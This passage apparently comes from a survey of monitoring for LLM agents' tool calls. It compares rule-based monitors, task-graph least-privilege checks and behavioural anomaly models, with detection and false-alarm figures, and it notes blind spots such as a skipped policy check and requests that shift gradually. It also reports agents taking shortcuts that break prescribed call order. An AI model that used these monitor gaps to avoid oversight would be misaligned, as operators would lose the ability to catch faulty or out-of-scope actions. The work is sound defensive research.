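The monitor raised compliance for five of the seven LLMs, and answer accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points on average. With a stricter version that ended a run after repeated violations of the same rule, compliance fell below the unmonitored level for three LLMs. A monitor can enforce only rules that a run can definitively break before it ends. A run breaks a rule that the customer must get a reply only by ending without one, so the monitor has to wait until then to check for a violation.

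DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many order violations to shortcuts, such as batching calls that should be made one after another. These shortcuts count as violations because the prompts prescribed a procedure.

Rules derived from a single correct run can also require accidental details of that run's order, so legitimate unseen sequences such as run U may violate them. The benchmark does not measure how often good runs with a different order raise false alarms.

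### Task requirements and past behaviour

The instructions for a run also include the customer's request. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) uses an LLM to turn each request into a graph of what the task requires. The graph lists goals, the tools allowed for each goal, limits on the tools' arguments, and any necessary order. The LLM receives the request, the agent's system message and the list of available tools, but nothing from the run itself. A program then checks each call against the graph in a few millionths of a second.

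Shavit compared this check with two models of past behaviour. Individual runs had only three to five calls, so he joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls for each of 12 simulated users. Both models used how often each tool was called, how varied its arguments were and the timing of calls. One model learned from the user's earlier good sessions, and the other learned from the current session as it progressed.

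Some test sessions contained calls that did not belong to the current task. In others, the requests changed, suddenly or gradually, to ones more typical of a different user. The table gives the share of altered events that each method detected when it flagged 5% of the events in held-out good sessions. Flagging events at random would detect 5% of the altered events.

| Method | Calls outside the task | Sudden change of requests | Gradual change of requests |
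|---|---|---|---|
| Task graph | 76% | 5% | 5% |
| Behaviour in earlier sessions | 7% | 24% | 13% |
| Behaviour in the current session | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| Earlier sessions plus the task graph's score | 12% | 20% | 9% |

For calls outside the task, the behavioural models added little or nothing. Including the task graph's score helped the model of earlier sessions slightly, but Shavit explains that the score only repeated information already in the graph's verdict. When the requests changed, the behavioural models added information that the graph lacked. Each new request produces a new graph, and the calls that serve the request look legitimate. In this case, including the graph's score made the model of earlier sessions worse.

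Shavit did not test a simpler combination, in which either method could raise an alarm. This might keep the strengths of both, although the operator would have to divide the permitted false alarms between them. Even if only 5% of events raised false alarms, a good session of 51 calls would produce two or three. The sessions were artificial, assembled from short runs of one older agent, and real users may have more distinctive habits.

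A task graph can also penalise novel runs, because the LLM has to predict which tools a good run will need. In Shavit's tests on separate tasks, at least 15% of good runs needed a tool that the graph omitted. Checking only the list of allowed tools flagged 16% of good tasks, and adding limits on arguments and order raised this to 40%. Exempting tools that only read the user's own data lowered the rate for the tool-list check from 16% to 9%.

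The graph might also miss the fault in run F, which is a missing policy check. Shavit's LLM puts one step before another only if the second needs the first one's result or the request states the order. The payment tool works without a policy check, and customers rarely ask for one. Without a required order between the two steps, the graph would allow every call in run F.

### Choosing between rules and learned behaviour

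Rules suit requirements that people can state and check in a log. They need no examples to accept run U, they catch violations even when those are common, and they can remain valid after an update. Adding a tool made the LumiMAS detector flag most good runs, but it would not affect a rule that the agent must check the policy before giving a refund.

The drawback is that the instructions must be complete and correctly extracted. Cao and colleagues note that their method cannot detect violations of the unwritten norms that experienced staff follow. A learned model sometimes can. For example, the process model discovered from the refund log rejects a second payment even if nobody wrote a rule against it, but it also rejects harmless retries of the lookup. The conditions that TraceAegis learns involve a similar trade-off.

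A clear violation of a mandatory rule can therefore justify blocking a refund, but a run that is only unusual is better sent to a reviewer. If the reviewer finds a fault, the operator can write a new rule against it. If the run was fine, the operator can add it to the examples used to update the learned model.
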